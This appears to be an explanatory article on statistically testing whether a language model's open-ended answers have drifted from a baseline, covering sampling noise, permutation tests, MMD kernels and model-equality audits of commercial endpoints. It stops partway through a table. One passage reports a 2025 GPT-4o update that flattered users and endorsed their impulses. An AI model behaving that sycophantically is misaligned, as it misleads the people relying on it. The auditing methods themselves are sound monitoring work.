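# How to measure whether a language model's open-ended behavior has moved away from a baseline

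## What does it mean for a model's behavior to be far from its baseline?

A large language model is a program that continues text, so when given a question, it writes an answer piece by piece. The companies that run these models often retrain them, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), or move them to cheaper hardware, and they sometimes break something by accident. Checking the effect of a change is fairly simple for a spam filter, because every message either is spam or is not. It is harder for a model that writes free text, because almost any request has many acceptable answers and the model rarely gives the same one twice. Measuring behavioral drift means comparing the current system's answers with those from an earlier version or period, called the baseline, and putting a number on the difference.

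Suppose a shop has a customer-support assistant made up of a model rented from an AI company, a system prompt that the shop wrote, a tool for looking up orders, and some settings. All of these shape the answers, so "system" here means all of them together. The AI company replaces the model with a newer version, and the shop's operator wants to know whether the assistant now behaves differently. The operator types "Can I return my kettle?" and gets a reply that differs from the one logged before the change. This difference alone doesn't show that the assistant's behavior has changed, because the old assistant might have written either reply.

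### An answer is one draw from a distribution

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the book's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

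The same multiplication, carried on to the end, gives every complete answer a probability. Write x for the prompt and y for the answer, made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Then

P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × P(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

For each prompt, then, the baseline is a probability distribution over all possible answers. Call it P(y|x), and call the current system's distribution Q(y|x).

P depends on both the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and a setting called temperature, so an operator can change P without changing the weights. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) explains that a temperature near zero leaves only the most probable token, and a very high one makes all tokens equally likely. If the four words above were the only candidates, lowering the temperature from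 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.58.

A model's answers can still vary at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question in the same wording several times at this setting. Depending on the model and the test, 0.2% to 4.9% of repeated runs differed in whether the answer was correct. They attributed this to small irregularities in the software that runs the models.

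Measuring how far a model's behavior is from its baseline means comparing distributions of outputs, and the answers in the log are samples from those distributions. One developer interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) called it "a huge problem" that a single output from model A could also have come from model B. Another, before there was programmatic access, had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times.

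### Averaging a distance over prompts

If the behavior of a system is one distribution per prompt, then the distance between two systems is naturally an average:

D(P, Q) = average over prompts x of d( P(·|x), Q(·|x) )

The dot stands for all possible answers, and d measures how far apart two distributions are. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a distance of this form to check whether companies that offer a public model are actually serving that model. To compute the formula, we first have to choose which prompts to average over, which features of an answer count, and what d is. Each choice can change the result a great deal.

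Start with the prompts. Suppose the old assistant approved 80% of refund requests itself and passed 20% to staff, and the new one does each half the time. Nothing else has changed. A simple choice for d is the total variation distance: add up the absolute differences in probability and halve the sum. For refund requests this gives (0.30 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.30, and for everything else 0. If half the operator's test questions are about refunds, D is 0.15. If the operator weights the questions by what customers really send, and one message in twenty is about a refund, D is 0.015. Both numbers are right, about different mixtures of requests. (That mixture, the workload, also moves over time, which causes trouble of its own.)

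The operator can hold the prompts fixed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes the usual precaution of giving both models the same prompts, so that differences in the answers reflect the models and not the prompts. A fixed collection of prompts used this way is called a probe set. Published probe sets can be very different from the prompts a model receives in a particular use. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave 32 models 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks. Those prompts cover a broad range of exam questions but poorly represent a use such as answering complaints about kettles.

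The refund example also implicitly chose which features to measure. It recorded only whether each answer was "approved" or "passed on", so D would not have changed if the new assistant had also become rude. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that if the only feature is whether an answer passes an automatic check, the distance can be zero even though P and Q differ. If every difference in the text counts instead, a changed comma counts as much as a refused refund.

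Scores for a single property lie between these extremes. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) gives each answer a behavior score between 0 and 1, for toxicity for example, and compares the baseline's scores with the current system's. It pools the scores from all prompts before comparing them, whereas the calculation above compares the answers to each prompt separately. For example, an old assistant might pass every refund request to staff and handle every warranty claim itself, while the new one does the reverse. If there are equally many of both, each assistant passes on half of its conversations, so the pooled distance is zero even though the distance measured prompt by prompt is as large as it can be.

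Another choice for d, besides total variation, is the KL divergence, the average log ratio of the two probabilities. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) averages it over prompts in this way to compare several hundred models. The KL divergence is not symmetric, so for the refund requests, where total variation gave 0.30, it is 0.19 if one averages over the baseline's answers and 0.22 if one averages over the current system's. It also has no upper limit, whereas total variation is at most 1. If the old assistant sometimes gave an answer that the new one never gives, the divergence from old to new is infinite.

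A distance of 0.2 means little without a scale. Qiao and colleagues turn each answer into a point in space and average the distance between two models' answers to the same prompt. Their closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, is about 6.8 apart, while GPT-2, a model from 2019, is about 88.5 from the others on average. A distance of 6.8 is small in that range, but it may still be large compared with the distance between two runs of one unchanged model, which differ because each answer is sampled at random. An operator has to know the distance between such runs, called the noise floor, before interpreting a measured difference.

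### What can change in a single answer

The choice of features is easier to judge with actual answers. A customer asks whether they can return a kettle, and the shop accepts returns within 30 days. The baseline assistant replies, "You can return the kettle within 30 days of purchase."

| What changes | What the current assistant writes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Returns on the kettle are possible for 30 days after purchase." | Meaning, tone and correctness |
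| Tone | "Oh no, poor you! You've got 30 whole days from purchase to send that kettle back!" | The rule, and its correctness |
| Meaning | "You can return the kettle to any of our shops." | Tone and correctness, if the shops do accept returns |
| Correctness | "You can return the kettle within 30 days of purchase." (The shop has since cut the period to 14 days.) | Every character |

A change in tone always changes some of the words, but it can leave the information the same. Correctness, in the last row, is different because it depends on the world as well as the answer, so it can change while the system does not. In practice, it matters more that a small change in the text can make a correct answer wrong. Replacing "30" with "60" changes one character and produces a wrong answer that costs the shop money, while the cheerful version changes nearly every word and costs the shop nothing. A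 measure of how much the text has changed would rank the cheerful version as farther from the baseline, which is the wrong order for the operator but the right one for someone who only cares whether the text has changed.

### Same system, same behavior, same quality

The question "Has the model changed?" can be about the model's identity, behavior or quality, and people discussing drift easily confuse the three.

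In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) ask only whether a model's parameters are the same today as they were at the start, not how large any change is or in what direction. The possible causes of change they list include further training, quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money), a new system prompt, different graphics cards, and requests that reach a badly configured server.

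If the weights, prompt, settings, tools and serving software are all the same, then P and Q are the same too, and answering the identity question also answers the behavior question. Operators can rarely establish this. They can usually confirm only that the model's name, or at best its weights, has not changed, which is much weaker evidence that its behavior is the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, gives an example. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic found that its programming interface and the software that runs the models were unaffected. The causes were in the product built around them: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning from the conversation, and a line in the system prompt that limited the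 length of answers. Tests of the model alone would not have detected these problems.

The opposite case, where a different model behaves almost the same, is also common. Gao and colleagues compared models with copies stored at lower precision. Their test easily detected the more coarsely rounded copies but was much worse at detecting the 16-bit copies, which were rounded the least. A 16-bit copy might well be good enough for a support operator, but it might not be for a researcher who has to reproduce an experiment exactly.

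An operator who updates a model for one task may also change its behavior on others. When Gao and colleagues trained a model a little further on computer code, their test could distinguish it from the original by its continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs. Almost any prompts will therefore do for testing whether a model is the same as the original.

A model's behavior can also change a lot while its quality barely changes. Faghih and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of Qwen3, a language model, and tested it on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, using several equivalent wordings. Accuracy fell by only 3 points, but the model became more likely to answer 25% of the questions correctly and less likely to answer 32% of them correctly. These figures still miss changes from one wrong answer to another. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) therefore measures separately how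 many answers changed, how many went from right to wrong, and how much overall accuracy changed.

Quality also depends on who is judging, and by what standard. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it, and has called the release the wrong decision. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Comparing the update with the previous version on that property might have revealed the problem, but it could only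 have shown that flattery had increased. Judging whether the increase made the model worse required a standard, which OpenAI had because its published principles for model behavior already discouraged flattery.

The shop would act differently depending on which of the three questions turns up a change. A change of identity is a reason to rerun the tests or ask the AI company what it changed. If behavior has changed, someone should read the new answers. Only a loss of quality is, by itself, a reason to go back to the old version.

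### What an observer can see

How well anyone can answer these questions depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

With black-box access, an observer sends prompts and reads the model's answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. A company that rents its model normally has this kind of access. Richter and colleagues imagine a regulator in the same position, who has certified a model and later wants to check through the public interface that it still behaves as it did. Such an observer sees only samples from P and Q, and has to pay for each one.

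Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. For measuring drift, the most useful part is the log probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before the draw. Log probabilities make small changes visible because they show how likely the other tokens were, which a single draw does not. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) could detect a single step of further training from the log probabilities of one output token. Many providers do not return log probabilities, and they have some reason not to, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

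White-box access means having the model's weights. This makes part of the identity question trivial, since one can compare two weight files directly, but it helps less with behavior. Two files that differ in a billion places may produce much the same answers. Nobody can yet tell from the weights how an assistant will treat a customer with a broken kettle, so one still has to prompt the model to find out.

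### Why exact match does not work

Exact-match accuracy, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, is an easy measure for multiple-choice questions. It fails for open-ended text because it would count every row of the kettle table except the last as wrong.

Counting how often the two systems write identical texts avoids the need for a reference, but it fails because a sample of practical size may contain no two identical answers, whether or not the system has changed. Gao and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, a model from Meta whose vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10 to the power of 1,277 possible texts of 250 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish with a negligible probability, but there are still far too many sensible ones for repeats to be common. If each token of a 50-token answer had an 80% chance of coming out the same the next time, the whole answer would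 repeat about once in 70,000 tries.

Another weakness of short-answer tests for this purpose, noted by Gao and colleagues, is that auditors usually run them by picking the most probable token at every step. This checks only the peaks of the distribution, while real users get samples from all of it.

Open-ended answers have to be compared by degree, which people can do. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), 47 participants rated ten models' answers to 62 questions, giving 29,140 ratings in all. "Drift" in that paper means distance from an expert's reference answer, not from an earlier version of the model. No team can repeat that after every update, so in practice software compares the answers. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the main analysis by Qiao and colleagues), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.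 A classifier is a smaller program trained to score one property, such as toxicity in the tests by Richter and colleagues. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare answers. Faghih and colleagues used several to check whether two wordings of a question meant the same thing, and human annotators agreed with the result for about 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined.

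## How different must two sets of answers be before the difference is real?

Software that compares two sets of answers will almost always report some distance between them, even when nobody has changed the assistant. The shop's operator therefore has to measure this noise floor first, by putting the same questions to the old assistant twice and comparing the two sets of answers. The distance between the old and new assistants is evidence of a change only if it is larger than the noise floor.

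### Why an unchanged system varies

Most of the variation comes from sampling, because one different draw near the start can change the rest of the answer. The smaller variation that Faghih and colleagues found at temperature zero has to do with how computers add numbers.

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and stores 1,230. Adding another 4 again leaves 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, and stores 1,240. A language model does billions of such additions for every token.

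*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why the order changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The routines that multiply matrices split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so one customer's answer can depend, very slightly, on how many other people are using the model at that moment. Thinking Machines also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result every time. This is evidence against the common explanation that the order changes because the chip's parallel processes finish unpredictably.

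The company also sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for serving models. In one test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, and the deterministic mode produced one. An operator who rents a model usually can't choose the mode.

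*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that batch size alone can cause variation on a single graphics processor. A large provider may also send requests to many processors of different kinds. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Results varied most for a small reasoning model using a common 16-bit number format. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers to the same question varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both kinds of variation disappeared on that test.

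Temperature zero removes the largest source of variation, but it magnifies the effect of rounding errors when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Software that always takes the most probable token would choose a different word in each run, and everything after that word would change too. At temperature 1, the same rounding error would only change how often each word comes up, by about 3 percentage points.

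How much an unchanged system varies also depends on the task. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on three kinds of financial task, 16 times per condition. They counted answers as identical only if every character matched. The table gives the share of identical answers, first at temperature 0 and then at 0.2.

| Model | Questions about company filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
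|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100%, 56% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100%, 88% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75%, 56% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56%, 25% | 100%, 100% | 88%, 88% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 13%, 13% | 13%, 31% | 13%, 13% |

Khatchadourian and Franco tested only five models, too few to support their conclusion that larger models are inherently less consistent and therefore unsuitable for regulated financial work. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers from a model about twice the size of the largest of these five, so the serving software is a more likely cause of the inconsistency than size. Sixteen runs are also too few for a precise estimate, since the 95% confidence interval for the true match rate extends down to 81% even when all 16 answers match. On database queries, GPT-OSS gave 2 consistent answers out of 16 at the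 lower temperature and 5 at the higher one, a difference that could easily be chance.

The shop's operator should therefore measure the noise floor on the shop's own questions. They should spread the two baseline runs over different hours and days, because two runs a minute apart may reach the same machines under the same load and make the system look steadier than it is. It's best to do this before the update, since the AI company may withdraw the old model afterwards.

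### More prompts or more answers

Both runs cost money, and the operator can spend it on more prompts or on more answers to each prompt. These reduce different errors. Suppose a program scores each answer from 0 to 1 for politeness, and the operator wants to know how far the average score has moved. The change will be larger for some prompts than for others, so a different set of prompts would have given a different average. The answers to each prompt also vary from draw to draw. If both systems give n answers to each of m prompts, then

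variance of the estimate = a² / m + 2b² / (m × n)

Here a is the standard deviation of the true change across prompts, and b is the standard deviation of the scores of answers to the same prompt. The 2 is there because both systems' scores vary.

Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.4. With 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, is 0.054. Collecting 100 answers per prompt lowers it only to 0.042, and with 25 prompts it can never fall below 0.04, however many answers are collected. Using 250 prompts with one answer to each lowers it to 0.038, with the same total of 250 answers as in the first case.

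This favors more prompts, with two exceptions. If the operator cares only about those 25 questions, the first term drops out and only the total number of answers matters. And when comparing whole distributions instead of averages, it matters how much the answers to each prompt vary, which can't be measured from a single answer per prompt.

### From a distance to a decision

A statistical test turns the comparison with the noise floor into a decision rule. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution, so P = Q. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor chooses a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below the threshold.

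*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) gives the standard definitions of the two errors such a rule can make. A type I error, or false positive, is a rejection when nothing has changed. A type II error is a failure to reject when something has changed. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change, which is one minus the probability of a type II error. Power is specific to a particular change and number of answers, since a large change is easier to detect than a small one.

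You can do a small permutation test by hand. A customer asks each of two assistants, an old one and a new one, how to open a kettle to repair it. Over four tries each, the old assistant never refuses and the new one always does. If the two systems were the same, the labels "old" and "new" would be arbitrary, and we could shuffle them among the eight answers. There are 70 ways to choose which four answers get the label "new".

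| Refusals among the four labeled "new" | Number of splits | Difference in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |

Only 2 of the 70 splits are as extreme as what the operator saw: the actual one and its mirror image. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029, so the operator rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 threshold. (The mirror image counts because a fall in refusals would have been a change too.)

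If the new assistant had refused only three times, the result would not have been significant, because 10 of the 70 splits would have been as extreme, giving a p-value of 0.14. With three answers from each system, even the most extreme result has a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10, so no change could pass the threshold. Suppose the new assistant refuses this question 80% of the time and the old one never does. With four answers from each system, the test detects the change only if the new assistant refuses all four times, so its power is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With eight answers from each system, five refusals are enough to pass the threshold, and the power rises to 94%.

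For longer samples a computer shuffles the labels at random, perhaps 1,000 times, instead of listing every split. The method works with any measure of difference and, as Ribero and colleagues note, it keeps the false positive rate at the chosen level for any sample size. It does assume that the answers would be interchangeable if nothing had changed. If the prompts differ, the auditor should shuffle the labels separately within each prompt. If all the old answers come from a quiet Sunday night and all the new ones from a busy Monday morning, the test may detect the load on the server and not the update. Running the test on pairs of baseline samples from different days will reveal this problem, because it should reject only about 5% of them. (The operator who repeats the test every day will get false alarms by chance alone, which calls for a different kind of test.)

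A p-value of 0.029 doesn't mean there is a 2.9% chance that the assistant is unchanged. With enough answers, even a small change can produce a tiny p-value. If the refusal rate rises from 2% to 3% and the operator has 10,000 answers from each system, the p-value will be far below 0.001, though most customers would never notice the difference.

### Measuring the difference between whole texts

The refusal test reduced each answer to a yes or no. To compare whole texts, we need a measure of the difference between two sets of answers. A common one is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a kernel, a function k(y, y′) that measures how similar two answers are.

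Imagine that each answer is a list of features, φ(y), and that the kernel multiplies the matching features of two answers and adds up the products. Let μ_P be the average feature list of the baseline's answers and μ_Q that of the current system's. The squared distance between the two averages is

μ_P · μ_P + μ_Q · μ_Q − 2 μ_P · μ_Q

The product μ_P · μ_P is just the average similarity of two independently drawn baseline answers, and the other products work the same way. This means that nobody has to write down the features, because the similarities are enough:

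MMD = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the current system − 2 × average similarity between them

(Some authors call the square root of this the MMD.) If the two systems are the same, a baseline answer is on average as similar to a current answer as to another baseline answer, and the terms cancel. For the kettle refusals, let the similarity be 1 if two answers both refuse or both comply, and 0 otherwise. Both within-system averages are 1 and the between-system average is 0, so the MMD is 2. The energy distance compares the same averages, using distances instead of similarities.

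The difference estimated from a sample will usually be a little above or below zero even when the two systems are identical. Shuffling the labels that mark which system gave each answer, and recomputing the estimate many times, shows how far from zero it gets by chance.

### The kernel decides what counts

Gao and colleagues compare several kernels for text. One gives a similarity of 1 to identical answers and 0 to all others. In theory it can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough samples, but long answers repeat so rarely that the MMD may be zero however much the model has changed. Another kernel counts all the pieces of text that two answers share. It can also detect any difference in theory, but it takes a lot of computation.

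The Hamming kernel, which worked best in most of their tests, is simpler. It counts the positions where two answers have the same token. The table compares two possible replies with the baseline's "You can return the kettle within 30 days of purchase," using words instead of tokens.

| Current reply | Identical text | Same word in the same place | Same return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can return the kettle within 60 days of purchase." | no | 9 of 10 | no |
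| "Yes, you can return the kettle within 30 days of purchase." | no | 0 of 11 | yes |

Adding "Yes" at the start moves every later word by one place, so no word matches the baseline word in the same position. This measure therefore puts the harmless reply as far from the baseline as possible, and the reply that promises customers an extra month very close to it.

The Hamming kernel also can't detect changes in which words appear together, because the averages depend only on how often each word appears in each position. If the old assistant says "Yes, madam" and "No, sir" equally often, and the new one says "Yes, sir" and "No, madam" equally often, the MMD is exactly zero.

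Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that counts edits, so that inserting "Yes" counts as only one change, but found it much weaker than the Hamming kernel. For an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, power was 16% with the edit kernel and 79% with the Hamming kernel. This is probably because their edit kernel falls exponentially with the number of edits, so two long answers that differ in many places have almost zero similarity, much as with exact matching.

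Ribero and colleagues find that no single two-sample test is best for every kind of difference. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works well when distributions differ smoothly but can miss a small, local difference, such as a rare answer that has become slightly more common. One remedy they study is combining several tests into one with a controlled false positive rate.

### Model Equality Testing

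Gao and colleagues call their whole procedure Model Equality Testing. In the main experiments they used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character piece of Wikipedia in one of five languages. They sampled at temperature 1, cut the answers off at 50 tokens, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each system. They computed the Hamming MMD, comparing only answers to the same prompt. To get a p-value, they measured the noise floor 1,000 times, each time drawing a pair of samples from the unchanged model and recording the distance between them. Shuffling the labels instead gave similar power.

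The changed models were copies stored at lower precision and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text. With 250 answers in each set and a 0.05 threshold, the test's median power to detect a change was 77.4%. It wrongly flagged the unchanged model as different 4% to 7% of the time, close to the 5% expected at that threshold.

Detection rates vary widely around the median from model to model. The test always detected 8-bit copies of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but it detected the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely more often than it raised false alarms. For Gemma 2 9B, the test missed even a 4-bit copy in 88% of trials. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that a model is unchanged, unless the auditor knows that the test has good power for that model and that kind of change. Increasing the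 number of answers per prompt from 10 to 50 raised the power for the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B from 30% to 96% in a harder version of the test, which compares characters instead of tokens. Adding prompts, with the same number of answers to each, also increased power.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider. The endpoints covered nine companies and four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Since a provider could reasonably run the weights in either 32-bit or 16-bit form, an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both forms. They also added coding and chat prompts for the smaller models and used a stricter threshold of 0.01. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Chance alone would produce less than one failure on average, so most of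 these differences were almost certainly real.

The test can't determine why a model fails. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and their answers were less varied than the reference model's. The difference in variety might come from different sampling settings or different weights. A failure also doesn't necessarily mean the answers are worse. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B failed on the coding prompts, even though it solved 68% of the problems, compared with 67% for the reference model. Across all pairs of versions, the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in how much their coding accuracy differed.

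Because the MMD is a distance, it can also measure how far an endpoint that fails the test is from the reference. Gao and colleagues measured the distances among 13 models, eight with public weights and five from OpenAI. Models from the same family were usually closer together than models of the same size, which suggests that training data matters more than scale. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about 0.03 from the reference, roughly the distance between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

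### Letting a classifier look for the difference

A classifier two-sample test trains a program to find differences between the two systems, so the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance which differences matter, as they would when choosing a kernel. The auditor gives both systems the same prompts, labels each answer "old" or "new", and trains a classifier on some of the answers to guess the label. The classifier is then tested on the remaining answers. If the two systems are the same, no classifier can do better than chance on average. With 100 test answers, half from each system, random guessing gets 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score of 60 is good evidence of a difference.

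With equal numbers of old and new answers, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ + ½ × the total variation distance between their distributions. The shop's old assistant approved 80% of refund requests and the new one approved 50%, so the distance between their decisions is 0.30. Someone who sees only the decision can therefore guess the assistant correctly at most 65% of the time.

The classifier has to be tested on different answers from those it was trained on, because it can memorize its training examples and appear to tell two identical systems apart. It's safest to split the answers by prompt, so that no prompt appears in both sets. Splitting leaves fewer answers for the test itself. The tests of Ribero and colleagues have the same drawback, because they use one part of the data to estimate how much likelier each answer is under one system than the other, and the rest to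 measure the divergence. Even if the systems differ, the score may be near 50% because the classifier was too simple or had too few examples. A high score can come from a trivial difference. If the new assistant opens every reply with "Yes," the classifier can score well by learning only that, and the operator will know that the assistant has changed but not whether its refund decisions have.

### Comparing actions instead of words

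Many current systems are agents, which call software tools as well as write text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the MMD to the tools a model chooses, to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises, even if the provider has added its own system prompt. Such additions seem to be common. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, 44% of the 75 endpoints examined reported a different number of prompt tokens than the model's official format would produce.

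Wang and colleagues tested how a hidden system prompt affects Model Equality Testing. They took five small models and changed only the system prompt, to a single space, a short standard sentence, or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The test found a difference from the original in 10 of the 15 comparisons, including three of the five where the only addition was a space. They count these as false positives because the weights were the same. That is right for an auditor who wants to know which model is running, but the shop's operator considers the system prompt part of the system and would want to know about the customer-service instructions.

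AgentProv asks the model to do a simple task and offers several tools that would do it equally well. One prompt is "Schedule a team sync for Thursday at 2pm," with tools named create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event. The tools have matching descriptions and appear in random order, so a preference has to come mostly from the name. The auditor runs each of 20 tasks 50 times and records which tool the model picks, or that it picked none or wrote a faulty call. The kernel is 1 if two answers to the same task use the same tool and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, the MMD for a task is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' rates of choosing each tool. If one model picks create_event 60% of the time and schedule_meeting 40%, and another picks them 30% and 70% of the time, the sum is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. A permutation test that shuffles labels within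 each task gives the p-value.

Exact matching is nearly useless for long texts, but it works here because there are only a few possible outcomes. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and never rejected a model compared with itself. Model Equality Testing did equally well on both counts, so AgentProv's advantage is that changed prompts affect it less. It rejected only 1 of the 15 comparisons in the system-prompt experiment. However, it wrongly rejected two of six models when Wang and colleagues added instructions of the kind that agent software uses.

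More answers per prompt can be worth the money, even if that means using fewer prompts. In these experiments, AgentProv detected 69% of the differences between models with 60 tasks and 5 answers to each, but 99% with 10 tasks and 25 answers to each, which is 250 answers in total rather than 300. Five answers are too few to estimate how often a model chooses each of several tools.

Of nine OpenRouter endpoints, Model Equality Testing rejected eight and AgentProv rejected two. Four of the endpoints that only Model Equality Testing rejected showed signs of a hidden prompt, so the wording of the answers may have changed while the model stayed the same, but nobody outside the providers knows what was running. AgentProv also accepted a 4-bit copy of one model, while Model Equality Testing rejected it. AgentProv would also miss a new system prompt that made the shop's assistant rude to customers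 but didn't change which tools it chose.

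## What do distances between embedded answers capture, and what do they miss?

Word-by-word measures such as the Hamming kernel can treat a rephrased answer as a completely different one. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A good embedding model turns these two sentences into nearly identical vectors (lists of numbers). Comparing vectors instead of words should therefore let the shop's operator ignore harmless rewording, but it detects some changes in meaning well and others badly, including some that cost the shop money.

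### From answers to a distance

The operator sends the same prompts to both assistants, collects several answers to each prompt, and runs every answer through the same embedding model. Embedding the answers is cheap. Rauba and colleagues calculated that embedding 100 million tokens cost between $2 and $13 at January 2025 prices.

The next step is to compare the old and new answers to each prompt separately, because the prompt largely determines where an answer lies in the embedding space. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) reports that when five models' answers to prompts from ten tasks were embedded, they grouped by task. If the operator mixed all the prompts together, the distance between answers about refunds and answers about deliveries would obscure any difference between the assistants. The last step is to sum or average the distances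 over all prompts.

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. There are three common ways to compare two sets of vectors.

The centroid cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two sets' average vectors, or centroids. It is easy to compute but doesn't capture how the answers spread around their average. The MMD has the same weakness if its kernel is plain cosine similarity, because it then equals the squared distance between the centroids of vectors scaled to length 1.

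The Fréchet distance also takes the spread into account. It fits a normal distribution to each set, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and in its usual squared form is

|μ_P − μ_Q|² + trace( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½ )

In one dimension this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

The energy distance uses all the pairs of answers:

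2 × average distance between the sets − average distance within the baseline − average distance within the current set

Suppose an embedding had only one dimension, warmth, with 0 for a curt answer, 1 for a polite one and 2 for a gushing one. The old assistant gives one curt and one gushing answer, at 0 and 2. The new one gives two polite answers, both at 1. Both centroids are at 1, so the distance between them is zero, although customers could tell the two assistants apart. The energy distance is twice the average distance between old and new answers, minus the average distance within each set. Every old answer is 1 away from every new one. Counting all pairs, including each answer with itself, the average distance is (0 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1 within the old set and 0 within the new set. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 1 − 1 − 0 = 1.

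The table compares the three measures for this set of new answers and two others. It uses the plain distance between centroids because angles are not useful in one dimension.

| New answers (baseline: 0 and 2) | Centroid distance | Fréchet distance | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
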